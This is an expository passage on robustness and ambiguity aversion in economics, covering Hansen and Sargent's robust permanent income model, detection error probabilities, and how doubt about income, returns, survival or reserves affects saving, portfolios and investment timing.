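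The proof starts from the ordinary consumer's plan, under which the gap m follows a random walk with shocks of standard deviation α. If the robust consumer follows the same plan, the worst-case model makes the gap grow by a factor ζ each period, on average. The condition for the robust consumer's best plan is then

m_t = β̂R · ζm_t

so ζ must equal 1/(β̂R), or β/β̂. In other words, the feared growth in marginal utility must exactly offset the extra impatience.

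It remains to find the ζ that the adversary would choose. Let P be the discounted harm, net of penalties, from a one-unit increase in the square of today's gap. This harm is one unit today plus β̂ζP from then on. Since β̂ζ equals β, P is 1/(1 − β), or 20 in the example. The adversary increases v until the marginal penalty equals the marginal harm, which gives v = −σαP times the next period's expected gap. Adding this shift to the random walk gives

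ζ = 1 / (1 + σα²/(1 − β))

Setting this equal to β/β̂ produces the formula for β̂.

With σ = −0.05, the robust consumer's discount factor is 0.928 and ζ is 1.023. Suppose a household has a bliss point of 200, like the quadratic household in earlier sections, and now spends 100. An ordinary consumer in this position expects to keep spending 100. A robust consumer makes the same choices but guards against a path on which spending falls to 97.7 next period and about 74 after ten periods. By QuantEcon's formula for the discounted spectrum, variation in the gap between spending and the bliss point is just over three times as strong in this worst case as in the reference model at the lowest frequency, and almost unchanged at the highest.

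### The breakdown point

Distrust cannot increase indefinitely in this model. As the penalty falls, the adversary makes the gap grow faster, and eventually the harm grows too fast for discounting to keep the total finite. The worst-case growth factor ζ must stay below the gross interest rate R, which requires σ to be above

σ_min = −(1 − β)²/α²

In QuantEcon's example, this breakdown point is about −0.110, where ζ reaches R = 1.053 and β̂ falls to β², or 0.9025. Below this value, the robust problem has no solution. Greater volatility moves the breakdown point closer to zero. Doubling the size of both income shocks would move it to about −0.028.

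### More patient or less patient?

A second equivalence theorem starts instead from a robust consumer whose discount factor β satisfies βR = 1. An ordinary consumer makes the same choices only if they are more patient, with a discount factor β̃ above β.

The Euler equation links marginal utility today and tomorrow. Because βR = 1, it implies that the robust consumer plans for the gap to stay constant, on average, under the worst-case model. Expected income is higher under the reference model, so the gap tends to shrink and spending tends to rise. At the same interest rate, an ordinary consumer would choose a rising path only if they were more patient, so that βR was above 1.

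Hansen and Sargent give a formula for β̃ in terms of the variance of spending changes under the plan that the two consumers share. For the consumer described here, it reduces to

β̃ = β(1 − βk)/(1 − k)

where k = σ/σ_min measures distrust as a fraction of its breakdown value. With σ = −0.05, k is 0.45 and β̃ is 0.990. QuantEcon's chart of this relation uses the ordinary consumer's variance of 0.022725 instead, which would give only 0.967. The shared plan has a higher variance because the robust consumer responds more strongly to news.

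The table shows both theorems for σ = −0.05 and an interest rate of 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3 per cent.

| Consumer held fixed, with βR = 1 | Ordinary consumer's discount factor | Robust consumer's discount factor | Expected spending in the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.950 | 0.928 | Constant |
| Robust | 0.990 | 0.950 | Rising |

In both rows, the robust consumer is less patient than the standard one. The literature can seem to contradict itself because some descriptions of this fact hold the discount factor constant and others hold behaviour constant. Hansen and Sargent hold the discount factor constant and write that, for saving, adding robustness is equivalent to making the consumer more patient, since it has the same effect on behaviour as a higher discount factor. QuantEcon describes the 1999 result as an equivalence between robustness and "an increase in impatience",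 because the robust consumer must be more impatient for behaviour to stay the same. In QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, which shares the 1999 paper's title, the robust model is confusingly described as equivalent to a standard one "with a lower discount factor". Read literally, this wrongly gives the lower discount factor to the standard consumer.

Hansen and Sargent illustrate the version with more patience using numbers based on US data. An ordinary consumer with a quarterly discount factor of 0.9971 has a gap that follows a random walk, with shocks of standard deviation 4.38. Setting σ to −0.0000002 makes the gap shrink by 0.24 per cent a quarter and raises the standard deviation of its shocks to 8.05. An ordinary consumer with a discount factor of 0.9995 behaves exactly the same way. This σ looks tiny only because its value depends on the units of consumption,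 and by the formula above it is 46 per cent of the breakdown value.

The shocks to spending are larger because the robust consumer adjusts spending by a larger fraction of any change in wealth. That fraction is (1 − β)/(1 − βk) instead of 1 − β, so in the example with σ = −0.05 it rises from 0.050 to 0.088. Luo and Young (2014), in *Induced Uncertainty, Market Price of Risk, and the Dynamics of Consumption and Wealth*, point out that prudence in the form of exponential utility, by contrast, adds a fixed amount to saving and does not change the response to wealth.

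The same formula shows how much robustness can increase saving when the discount factor stays at 0.95. Without distrust, the household with a bliss point of 200, no assets and an expected income of 100 in every period spends all 100. With distrust at 10 per cent of the breakdown value, it spends 89.5 and saves 10.5. At 45 per cent (σ = −0.05), it spends 24 and saves 76. At 53 per cent it spends nothing, and beyond that the quadratic model gives negative spending. The breakdown value is therefore a mathematical limit and a poor guide to how much distrust is reasonable. Above 51 per cent, the matching ordinary consumer would need a discount factor greater than 1, which also strains the comparison with patience.

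### How much distrust is reasonable?

Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing the parameter based on how hard it is to tell the worst-case model from the reference model using the available data, since a consumer has little reason to fear a distortion that past data would already have revealed. The detection error probability measures this difficulty. Suppose a statistician has T observations and picks whichever model makes them more likely. The detection error probability is the average of how often the statistician picks the worst-case model when the reference model is true and how often they pick the reference model when the worst-case model is true. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart.

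In QuantEcon's simulations with σ = −0.066, where the worst-case growth factor is 1.031, the detection error probability falls from 0.41 with 20 observations to 0.33 with 40, 0.15 with 80 and 0.02 with 160. A consumer could reasonably worry about this distortion with 40 observations but not with 160. QuantEcon uses a threshold of 0.2, which it attributes to Hansen and colleagues. With 40 observations, every value of σ above the breakdown point meets this threshold, because the probability is still 0.203 at the breakdown point itself. With 160, the probability drops below 0.2 well before σ reaches that point.

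Detection error probabilities are also easier to compare across studies than σ. If a researcher measures consumption in cents instead of dollars, α² rises by a factor of 10,000 and σ must fall by the same factor to represent the same distrust, but the detection error probability does not change.

These values are only illustrative. QuantEcon treats the periods as quarters, and a quarterly discount factor of 0.95 implies an annual interest rate of 23 per cent. Its simulations start with the consumer at the bliss point, where the adversary's shift is zero. A consumer who starts well below that point would face a larger shift, which would be easier to detect. The general conclusion depends less on these values. If the income process is stable, accumulating evidence narrows the range of plausible distortions, so saving that comes from distrust of the model should decline.

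### What the US data can show

Hansen and colleagues fitted the model to 107 quarters of US data, from the start of 1970 to the third quarter of 1996. According to QuantEcon, they measured consumption as spending on services and non-durable goods, and investment as spending on durable goods plus gross private investment. Their version includes habits, so satisfaction depends on current spending relative to a weighted average of past spending. The habit stock keeps 68 per cent of its value each quarter and has a weight of 2.443. Twice the log-likelihood is 779.05 with habits and 762.55 without, which is strong evidence for including habits.

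The estimated discount factor is 0.9971 a quarter. This implies an annual interest rate of 1.2 per cent on data from which the researchers had removed growth of 0.33 per cent a quarter, and 2.5 per cent after adding that growth back. Income again has a persistent and a temporary component, and the larger root of the persistent one is 0.998, almost as persistent as a random walk. If one ignores habits, these estimates imply that a temporary shock changes spending by 2 per cent of its initial size. A persistent shock changes spending by about twice its initial size, because income keeps moving in the same direction for several quarters after the shock. (QuantEcon's figure of 41 per cent counts only the first 50 quarters.)

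Consumption and investment data cannot determine σ, which measures distrust of the model, so Hansen and colleagues first estimated the model with σ = 0 and then worked out which combinations of distrust and impatience would fit equally well. Their estimate of 0.9971 is the discount factor only if Americans trust their model of income, as σ = 0 assumes. At the breakdown point, the discount factor would be the square of that number, 0.9942, so the same data allow annual rates of impatience from about 1.2 to 2.4 per cent.

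### Telling robustness from patience

Robust and ordinary consumers who save identically can still value risky assets differently. Suppose the adversary lowers the average income shock by 0.15 standard deviations. The robust consumer then values an asset that pays only after below-average news as if it had a 56 per cent chance of paying, while the ordinary consumer uses 50 per cent. Because both have the same marginal utility, the robust consumer would pay more for this asset, which works like insurance. A change in patience can't create this difference because it changes the value of all payments at a given date by the same proportion.

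Economists summarise such differences by the market price of risk, the highest extra return per unit of standard deviation that investors can earn. Distrust contributes a factor to asset prices with a standard deviation of

√(exp(v²) − 1) ≈ |v|

As QuantEcon explains, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation produces a market price of risk of about 0.10. Doubts about a shift that is hard to detect in the data can therefore substantially affect prices. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) extends the model to a consumer who cannot observe part of the economy's state, and uses detection error probabilities to limit the consumer's distrust.

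Changes in prices over time offer further evidence. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) models an investor who especially fears that low growth will persist and that high growth will not. These fears make the price of uncertainty vary over time, which a constant discount factor would not do, whatever its value.

However, asset prices do not show that the consumer is averse to ambiguity. Hansen and Sargent prove that the robust consumer's decisions are identical to those of a consumer who fully trusts the model but is more averse to risk than standard utility allows. This second consumer replaces expected future utility E[U] with

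(2/σ) · log E[ exp(σU/2) ]

which gives extra weight to bad outcomes when σ is negative. If U is normally distributed with variance s², the formula lowers its value by −σs²/4. QuantEcon shows that the same factor appears in asset prices under both interpretations. Prices can therefore separate robustness from patience, but they cannot separate distrust of known odds from strong dislike of them. Detection error probabilities help a researcher judge whether the explanation based on distrust is plausible, since they show how large a modelling error the consumer would have to fear.

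Survey data on beliefs might also distinguish robust consumers from ordinary ones, because robust consumers act on a more pessimistic forecast. But a survey would reveal this only if people reported the forecast they act on. A robust consumer's best guess is still the reference model, so if asked to predict next year's income, they could give the same answer as an ordinary consumer.

Saving can also provide evidence of distrust, but only through the response to a known change in income volatility. The equivalence holds for one income process at a time, since β̂ depends on α². Suppose a robust consumer with σ = −0.05 has a discount factor of 0.928, and a reform halves α². Matching the ordinary consumer would now require a discount factor of 0.939, so the robust consumer is too impatient and starts to run down assets, while the ordinary consumer does not react. In practice, researchers would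 have to separate this response from the effect of prudence, which also makes people save less when income becomes safer.

### An economy of savers with different degrees of distrust

QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends the equivalence to a whole economy. In a Bewley model, named after the economist Truman Bewley, many households face their own income shocks and can trade only a risk-free bond. Here the households differ in how much they distrust the income model, and each is just impatient enough to offset its distrust. The table shows four of these households.

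| Robustness parameter σ | Discount factor | Worst-case growth of the gap, ζ | Detection error probability, 40 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| −0.033 | 0.936 | 1.015 | 0.43 |
| −0.066 | 0.922 | 1.031 | 0.33 |
| −0.099 | 0.907 | 1.047 | 0.23 |

Every household spends 5 per cent of its assets, all of its permanent income and 5 per cent of its temporary income. QuantEcon solved each household's problem separately, and the coefficients agreed to at least eleven decimal places. In a simulation of 20,000 households, the correlation between distrust and spending after 40 periods was −0.0002. The variance of spending across households grew by α² each period, as the ordinary model predicts.

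The equilibrium interest rate is also the same as in an economy where everyone trusts the model. The less patient households distrust the model more, and the extra saving this causes exactly offsets their impatience at every date. No group therefore gains wealth relative to another, whereas the most patient households usually end up with all the wealth when patience differs.

The construction shows how little can be learned from saving data, but it is unlikely to describe a real population, because there is no evident reason why each person's impatience should exactly offset that person's distrust. The match is also fragile: changing a household's discount factor by 1 per cent altered some coefficients of its spending rule by between 0.26 and 1.7. If all households had the same discount factor, the more distrustful ones would save more and gradually become richer than the others.

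Even then, greater distrust throughout the population would not necessarily increase total saving. When one household's bond is another's debt, households can't all build up bonds at once, so the interest rate falls until they no longer want to. Luo, Nie and Young (2015), in *Ambiguity, Low Risk-Free Rates, and Consumption Inequality*, find this effect in a model with exponential utility. In their model, distrust acts like additional risk aversion. The effective coefficient is the household's true risk aversion plus ϑ/ψ, where ϑ measures robustness and ψ measures willingness to shift spending over time.

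The real risk-free rate in the United States averaged 1.87 per cent between 1981 and 2010. Without distrust, the model needs a risk-aversion coefficient of 15 to 24 to produce a rate this low, but most macroeconomists consider values above about 10 unreasonable. Adding distrust allows the model to produce the same rate with a much lower coefficient. Luo and colleagues also estimate that a typical household would give up about 15 per cent of its initial wealth to learn the true process behind its income. Distrust can therefore greatly affect interest rates and welfare without adding to the economy's total stock of bonds. Total wealth can grow only if the economy can accumulate assets such as the capital in Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's model or claims on other countries.

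### Consumers who cannot observe their own wealth exactly

The consumers described so far distrust their model but know their current position. Luo and Young add rational inattention, the idea that people can process only a limited amount of information. The consumer now sees only a noisy signal of permanent income, meaning assets plus the expected discounted value of earnings, and updates an estimate of it each period. The Kalman gain g, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to the new signal and is lower for consumers who can process less information.

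Inattention makes the estimate of permanent income more volatile than permanent income itself, because of the noise in the signal and because the interest rate magnifies past errors. The variance of changes in the estimate is

g / (1 − (1 − g)R²)

times the variance of changes in true permanent income. If R is 1.01, this ratio is 1.02 when g is 0.5 and 1.22 when g is 0.1. The adversary can shift the average of the noise as well as the average of the income shocks, so inattention gives the adversary more room. The consumer fears spending freely on the strength of a good signal and then discovering that permanent income was low all along, and saves more to guard against this. In earlier work with Jun Nie, Luo and Young used this type of robustness to help explain how consumption varies relative to income in small open economies.

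The consumer may also distrust the Kalman gain, the rule for learning from the signals. In Luo and Young's model, a consumer who fears that this rule is wrong gives new signals more weight, which reduces uncertainty about permanent income and therefore precautionary saving. Distrust of the shocks raises saving instead, and both effects are stronger for consumers who can process less information.

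## When ambiguity aversion reduces saving, investment and market participation

In the models above, savers face ambiguity about their income but know the return on their savings. When something else is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion can reduce saving instead of increasing it. Preferences with increasing absolute ambiguity aversion can also reduce saving, but most of the reversals in this section depend on what is ambiguous and don't require unusual preferences.

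### Doubt about the return on saving

Miao (2003), in *Consumption and Saving Under Knightian Uncertainty*, contrasts a wage earner who is unsure of next year's pay with a self-employed person who is unsure what their capital will earn. Savings protect the wage earner, but for the self-employed person, "the more one saves, the more one stands to lose".

Suppose a household has w today and no income tomorrow. If it saves s and earns a gross return R, it spends Rs tomorrow. Its utility is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so its marginal utility is c^(−γ). The number 1/γ is its elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily it moves spending between dates when the return changes. Under a prior Q, the best choice satisfies

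(w − s)^(−γ) = β · E_Q[ R · (Rs)^(−γ) ] = β · s^(−γ) · E_Q[ R^(1−γ) ]

The return appears twice in the middle expression. The first R captures the substitution effect. When the return is poor, a unit saved buys less tomorrow, so saving is less attractive. The R inside the marginal utility captures the income effect. A poor return also leaves the household with less to spend, so it values each unit more. The product of the two is R^(1−γ). When the return falls, this product falls if the elasticity is above 1 (γ below 1), and the household saves less. If the elasticity is below 1, the product rises and the household saves more. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the return drops out, as the price level did when only inflation was uncertain.

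Miao's solution for a maxmin household is

s = w / (1 + (βm)^(−1/γ))

where m is the value of E[R^(1−γ)] under the worst prior. Suppose the household has 100, β is 1, and each unit saved turns into either 1.5 or 0.5. The chance of the poor return lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a maxmin household plans for 0.6. If the return were a sure 1, every household in the table would save 50.

| Elasticity of intertemporal substitution | Saving with even odds | Saving with maxmin preferences |
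|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1/2 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| 1/4 | 58.8 | 59.8 |

Ambiguity changes saving in the same direction as known risk, whose effect Sandmo identified in 1970. The effect of ambiguity is larger when the set of priors is wider.

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1, as Macaulay and Shi (2023) note in *Ambiguity Averse Portfolio Choices in an Aging Population*. On Miao's assumptions, then, ambiguous returns would usually raise saving. But those assumptions leave out any income tomorrow, and such income weakens the income effect. If the household also earns a sure y tomorrow, a lower return reduces the benefit of saving whenever

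γ · Rs/(Rs + y) < 1

The fraction is the share of tomorrow's spending that comes from savings. A household with an elasticity of 1/2 therefore saves less when returns worsen if savings will cover less than half of its spending. Logarithmic utility is no longer neutral either. With 100 today, a sure 50 tomorrow and the same uncertain return, the logarithmic household saves 22.9 at even odds and 20.0 with maxmin preferences. Doubt about returns is thus most likely to reduce saving among people who will live mainly on wages or a pension, and to increase it among people who will live on their capital.

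In practice, savers also choose where to invest. Garces and Shen (2024), in *Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment*, study an investor who continuously divides wealth between stocks, a safe asset and consumption. They prove that if the investor cannot sell short and the market's parameters do not vary randomly, greater ambiguity aversion lowers the fraction of wealth consumed when γ is above 1 and raises it when γ is below 1, as in Miao's condition.

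The portfolio, by contrast, shifts away from stocks in both cases. If a source of stock risk has a positive market price θ, the investor's exposure to it is θ/(γ + η), where η measures aversion to ambiguity about that source. In Garces and Shen's example, an η of 1 cuts exposure to the best-rewarded source from 1.18 to 0.95 when γ is 4, and from 5.27 to 2.49 when γ is 0.9. The second investor saves slightly less in total but moves a much larger amount out of stocks.

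Macaulay and Shi use multiplier preferences to study which savers avoid stocks the most. A wealthy saver has more money at stake, but a poor saver suffers more from each unit lost. If the elasticity is below 1, the second effect is stronger, so the young and the poor plan for worse returns and hold a smaller share of their wealth in stocks. Longer lives widen the gap because the young must make their money last. In a simulation using US life expectancy in 2100, the share in stocks rises 9 per cent more steeply with age than it does now.

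### Doubt about the length of life

Ambiguity aversion can reduce saving when people are unsure how long they will live, because savings are of no use to someone who dies before spending them. Suppose a household with logarithmic utility has 100 today, no later income and no heirs. Its chance of surviving to the second period is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and death has a utility of 0. If it knew the chance was p, it would save 100p/(1 + p), which is 41.2 at the midpoint of 0.7. A maxmin household plans for the worst case, 0.5, and saves only 33.3.

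This result holds only if the household in the model prefers life to death. Suppose a modeller uses the common utility function −1/c and leaves the utility of death at 0. Every amount of spending then has negative utility, so the household regards death as an improvement and a long life as the worst case. Maxmin preferences raise its saving from 45.6 to 48.7, whereas they would lower it to 41.4 if it preferred life to death. The amounts people in the United States pay to reduce their risk of dying imply a value of about 10 million dollars per life, which is strong evidence that they prefer life to death.

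For a wide class of recursive preferences, people buy fewer annuities as they become more averse to ambiguity, even though sellers usually present annuities as insurance against outliving one's savings. This result applies to people who value life, never prefer an option that is worse in every outcome, and hold both annuities and bonds. An annuity pays more than a bond if its owner survives and nothing otherwise, while the owner's heirs inherit the bonds. As these people become more averse to ambiguity, they move money from annuities to bonds, which leaves them less to spend if they survive.

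An annuity pays only if the buyer survives, which is the good outcome. An ambiguity-averse person wants to move resources towards the bad outcome, early death, and so shifts from annuities to bonds, which still have value then. Life insurance pays out on death, so it also becomes more attractive. If annuities are unavailable, ambiguity aversion raises saving when an extra unit of wealth would be worth more to the heirs than to the living saver. It lowers saving when the extra unit would be worth less, as it must be if there are no heirs.

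However, actual beliefs about survival are pessimistic at some ages and optimistic at others. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2013), in *A Life-Cycle Model with Ambiguous Survival Beliefs*, compare answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, with life tables. People aged 50 to 70 underestimate their chance of reaching a given later age by about 10 to 20 percentage points, while those around 85 overestimate it by 15 to 20 points.

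Groneck and colleagues explain both errors with a model in which people learn about survival from experience but never fully trust what they learn. In simplified form, someone whose true chance is p acts on

(1 − δ)p + δλ

where δ is the degree of ambiguity and λ the degree of optimism. With δ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, a true chance of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a true chance of 0.1 becomes 0.26. Young people, whose chances are high, therefore underestimate them, while the very old overestimate theirs.

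The table compares the model with US data. It gives assets as a percentage of those held at 62, the average retirement age. The people with ambiguous beliefs do not foresee that their beliefs will change.

| | Saving rate, ages 25–54 | Assets at 75 | Assets at 85 | Assets at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data | 9.5% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 47.9% |
| Model, correct survival beliefs | 13.5% | 70.0% | 37.0% | 9.1% |
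| Model, ambiguous survival beliefs | 9.4% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |

Ambiguous beliefs account for low saving by the young and slow spending by the old, and the fit is good until about age 85. They also make people save 5.5 percentage points less of their income than they had planned. Groneck and colleagues chose the discount rate to match asset holdings, so part of the fit is by design, but the results barely change if they keep the rate that suits correct beliefs. Of the usual rival explanations, a strong preference for immediate spending explains only why the young save little, and a wish to leave bequests explains only why the old keep their assets.

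Ambiguity aversion alone would explain only half of the pattern. A fully pessimistic person has a λ of 0 and underestimates their chance of survival at every age, so they would run down their assets in old age faster than people in the data do. The slower spending comes from the optimistic part of these beliefs.

### Staying out of the market

Ambiguity about an asset's payoff can keep an investor from holding any of it. Suppose an asset pays 100 or 0, and the chance of 100 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin investor with no other exposure to the asset considers a small trade at price q. The worst prior for a buyer gives an expected payoff of 40, so buying is worthwhile only if q is below 40. The worst prior for a short seller, who must hand over whatever the asset pays, gives an expected payoff of 60, so short selling is worthwhile only if q is above 60. At prices between 40 and 60, the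 investor neither buys nor sells short.

This is the no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. In standard theory, an investor who gives 100 a chance of one half buys below 50 and sells short above it, and holds nothing only at exactly 50. Risk aversion makes the position smaller but does not create a gap, because the risk in a very small position is negligible. An earlier version, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1988), also shows that the interval widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) write the interval for any asset X as

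[ I(X), −I(−X) ]

In maxmin terms, I(X) is the lowest expected payoff across the priors and −I(−X) is the highest.

At a price of 45, an investor with wealth of 100, logarithmic utility and a known chance of one half spends 9.1 on the asset, while the maxmin investor spends nothing. At 35, both buy, but the first investor spends 23.1 and the maxmin investor spends 7.7.

The interval arises only in models like maxmin, where the worst prior switches abruptly as the investor moves from buying to selling. In the smooth model and under multiplier preferences, a very small holding barely changes the weights on the priors. An investor who gives the 0.4 and 0.6 priors equal weight therefore values the first small unit at 50 and behaves like a standard investor near that price. Ambiguity aversion still reduces the investor's holdings but does not keep them out of the market.

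The interval also depends on the investor's other exposures. Suppose a worker with logarithmic utility earns 50 if the asset pays 100, and 150 if it pays 0. The worker is worse off when the asset pays, so the worst prior gives that outcome a probability of 0.6. The worker would pay up to 81.8 for a first small unit, compared with 75 if the odds were known to be even. Ambiguity aversion raises demand in this case because the asset insures the worker against low earnings.

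Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, find the same non-participation in continuous time. Their maxmin investor holds none of an uncertain asset if the interest rate lies between the lowest and highest average returns that the investor considers possible. If even the lowest average return is above the interest rate, the share of wealth in the asset is

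(lowest average return − interest rate) / (γ × highest possible variance)

If the average return could be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent, volatility could be as high as 20 per cent and γ = 2, the investor stays out entirely when the interest rate is 4 per cent. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the investor puts 12.5 per cent of wealth in the asset, while someone sure of a 6 per cent average return would put in 50 per cent.

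Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues look for this behaviour in a representative survey of US households in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* (2016). They measure ambiguity aversion with questions based on Ellsberg's urns. Respondents choose between a box with a known mix of coloured balls and one with an unknown mix, and the survey adjusts the known mix until they are indifferent between the two. For example, someone who finds a known 40 per cent chance of winning as good as the unknown box is averse to ambiguity.

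As the theory predicts, ambiguity-averse people are less likely to own stocks and hold a smaller fraction of their wealth in them. In an earlier draft, *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013), participation was 3.9 percentage points lower among ambiguity-averse respondents. The difference is meaningful but far too small to explain why so many households own no stocks. It is also a correlation, so some other trait could explain both the answers about urns and the reluctance to invest.

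Dimmock and colleagues find that ambiguity-averse people are less likely to own foreign stocks but more likely to own stock in the company they work for. Employer stock is very risky, since workers can lose both their jobs and their savings if the company fails. Risk aversion alone would therefore predict less of it, so a preference for the familiar fits the evidence better.

### An exception in which doubt increases demand

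Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*, shows that greater ambiguity aversion can make an investor hold more of an ambiguous asset, even when the investor has no other income for the asset to hedge. As with saving, this exception arises because the prior the investor fears most may be one under which a larger position is better.

Suppose an investor with 100 and logarithmic utility can hold cash or an asset, but does not know which of two descriptions of the asset is right. Under the first, the asset gains 10 per cent for certain. Under the second, it doubles with probability 0.75 and otherwise becomes worthless. An investor who gives the descriptions equal weight puts 56.4 in the asset. At that holding, the first description gives lower expected utility, because a 10 per cent gain is small compared with a good chance of doubling. An ambiguity-averse investor therefore gives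 the first description more weight and, because the asset is safe under that description, invests more. A maxmin investor puts in 75.1, the amount at which both descriptions give the same expected utility.

Ambiguity aversion has made this investor more exposed to a total loss. The same thing happened in the saving example, where the household saved less because it feared a sure 90 more than a gamble that might leave it with 10. Gollier gives conditions that rule out such cases by restricting how the priors can differ, much as the stochastic-dominance conditions do for saving.

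Ambiguity aversion can also reduce investment in one risky asset even when total risky holdings rise. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that a robust investor's total risky holdings can exceed those of an investor who trusts the model. With two risky assets, the robust investor holds more of one and less of the other.

### Waiting to invest

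When an investment is irreversible, its timing also matters. Suppose a risk-neutral firm can pay 100 for a project that earns a sure 20 this year. At the end of the year, the firm will learn whether the project is worth 150 or 70 from then on, with even odds. If it invests now, its expected gain is 110 + 20 − 100 = 30. If it waits, it loses this year's 20 but can avoid investing when the value turns out to be 70. Its expected gain from waiting is half of 150 − 100, or 25, so the firm invests now.

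If the project becomes riskier, with values of 170 and 50, investing now is still worth 30, but waiting is worth half of 70, or 35. The firm therefore waits, and the opportunity is worth more than before. Greater risk usually has this effect because a firm that can choose not to invest when the project's value turns out to be low benefits from a wider spread of values.

If the values are again 150 and 70, but the chance of the higher value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a maxmin firm plans for 0.3. Investing now is worth 94 + 20 − 100 = 14, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. The firm again waits, but the value of the opportunity has halved from 30 to 15. Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki showed in 2007 that greater risk raises the value of an irreversible investment opportunity, while greater ambiguity lowers it. An observer who saw only the delay could not tell whether risk or ambiguity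 had increased, but could tell from the price the firm would accept for its right to invest, which would be higher with more risk and lower with more ambiguity.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) shows that ambiguity can hasten a decision or delay it, depending on whether the ambiguity is mainly about the payoff from waiting or from acting. Suppose a patent owner can sell today for 20, or wait for a buyer who will pay either 50 or nothing. If the chance of 50 is one half, waiting is worth 25. If the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a maxmin owner values waiting at only 15 and sells at once. Both this owner and the firm that waits end up holding more cash, because cash is the only asset in these examples whose value neither of them doubts.

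### When the reserve itself is in doubt

When the chance of the low income lay between 0.4 and 0.6, maxmin preferences raised the saving of the 150-or-50 household from 11.2 to 14.6. This effect can reverse if the household also suspects that its bank might fail when its income is low, as could happen in a recession, and return only half of the deposit. If the household knows only that the chance of a failure, given low income, is between 0 and 0.5, it saves 6.4 under maxmin preferences, while an otherwise identical household that averages the priors saves 7.7. If that chance could be as high as 1, the maxmin household would save nothing and the averaging household 3.4.

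The two maxmin households are equally worried about their income, but ambiguity aversion raises saving only in the one that trusts the bank. It lowers saving in the other because doubt about the bank reduces the value of savings in the outcome where the household needs them.

Investors may stop holding even government bonds as a reserve when the interest rate is ambiguous. Lin and Riedel let both the interest rate and the return on the uncertain asset be ambiguous. A saver fears the lowest possible rate and a borrower fears the highest, so an investor may neither buy bonds nor borrow, and instead put all their wealth in the uncertain asset. Suppose γ is 2, volatility is at most 20 per cent and the lowest average return on the asset is 9 per cent. With a known interest rate of 2 per cent, the investor keeps 12.5 per cent of wealth in bonds. If the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent,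 the investor keeps none.

Ambiguity-averse people rely less on whatever they doubt, which may be their wages, their investments, their own survival or an insurer's promise to pay. They build up reserves only if they trust those reserves more than the alternatives.

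## Evidence from household surveys and experiments

To test whether ambiguity-averse people who are unsure about their income save more, a study would need to measure the same household's attitude to ambiguity, how unsure it is of the odds it faces, and how much it saves. Most studies measure only one or two of these. Laboratory experiments come closest to measuring all three. Participants in them save more when they don't know the odds, but ambiguity aversion is only one possible reason.

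### Measuring ambiguity prudence

Baillon's definition of ambiguity prudence is based on which situation a person would rather face ambiguity in. *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences* (Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen, 2017) turned this definition into choices between bets on cards. The participant does not know whether the cards in a deck are all red or all black. The chance of winning 30 euros is a half under one colour and a quarter under the other. The participant must also accept extra ambiguity under one of the colours, where the chance could be up to a quarter higher or lower. An ambiguity-prudent person accepts it under the colour with the better chance.

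Baillon and colleagues gave 199 students in Rotterdam 30 choices, five for each of six traits. On average, the students chose the ambiguity-prudent option 3.10 times out of five and the ambiguity-averse option 2.95 times, both significantly more than the 2.5 expected from random choice. Risk aversion (4.20) and risk prudence (3.54) were clearly stronger. In some choices the students preferred ambiguity, as when 142 of them chose a bet whose chance of winning lay anywhere between zero and two-thirds over one with a known chance of one-third. Risk prudence did not predict ambiguity prudence, so researchers cannot use one to measure the other.

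Passing this test does not guarantee extra saving. The φ that made the quadratic household borrow 1.6 can also pass. Written in terms of p, the chance of winning, it is φ(p) = −(1 − p)³. If the extra ambiguity moves the chance up or down by exactly a quarter, a person with this φ values the prudent bet like a known chance of 0.316 and the other bet like one of 0.300. The definition of ambiguity prudence is also unsettled. Laeven and Stadje (2025) propose another, in which a single preference defines ambiguity aversion when applied once and ambiguity prudence when applied twice.

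Baillon reports that ambiguity prudence correlates with financial behaviour, which suggests that the trait matters outside the laboratory, but this correlation does not show that ambiguity causes people to save. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013) found that, in a representative sample of US households, half were averse to ambiguity, 12 per cent were neutral and 37 per cent sought it. More ambiguity could therefore raise saving in some households and lower it in others, and average saving might barely change.

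### Saving with unknown odds in the laboratory

In *The Effect of a Short Planning Horizon on Intertemporal Consumption Choices*, Carbone and Infante (2014) tested saving directly. Thirty students in Siena each played through five "lives" of five periods. In every period they decided how many tokens to convert into money and how many to save at 40 per cent interest. Any tokens left at the end were worthless. The conversion rate fell as they converted more in one period, which gave them a reason to spread their spending across periods.

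One group received 10 tokens each period. The others received 5 or 15, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag with equal numbers of two colours. In the risk group, a participant opened the bag and counted the balls in front of everyone, while the ambiguity group never learned what was in it.

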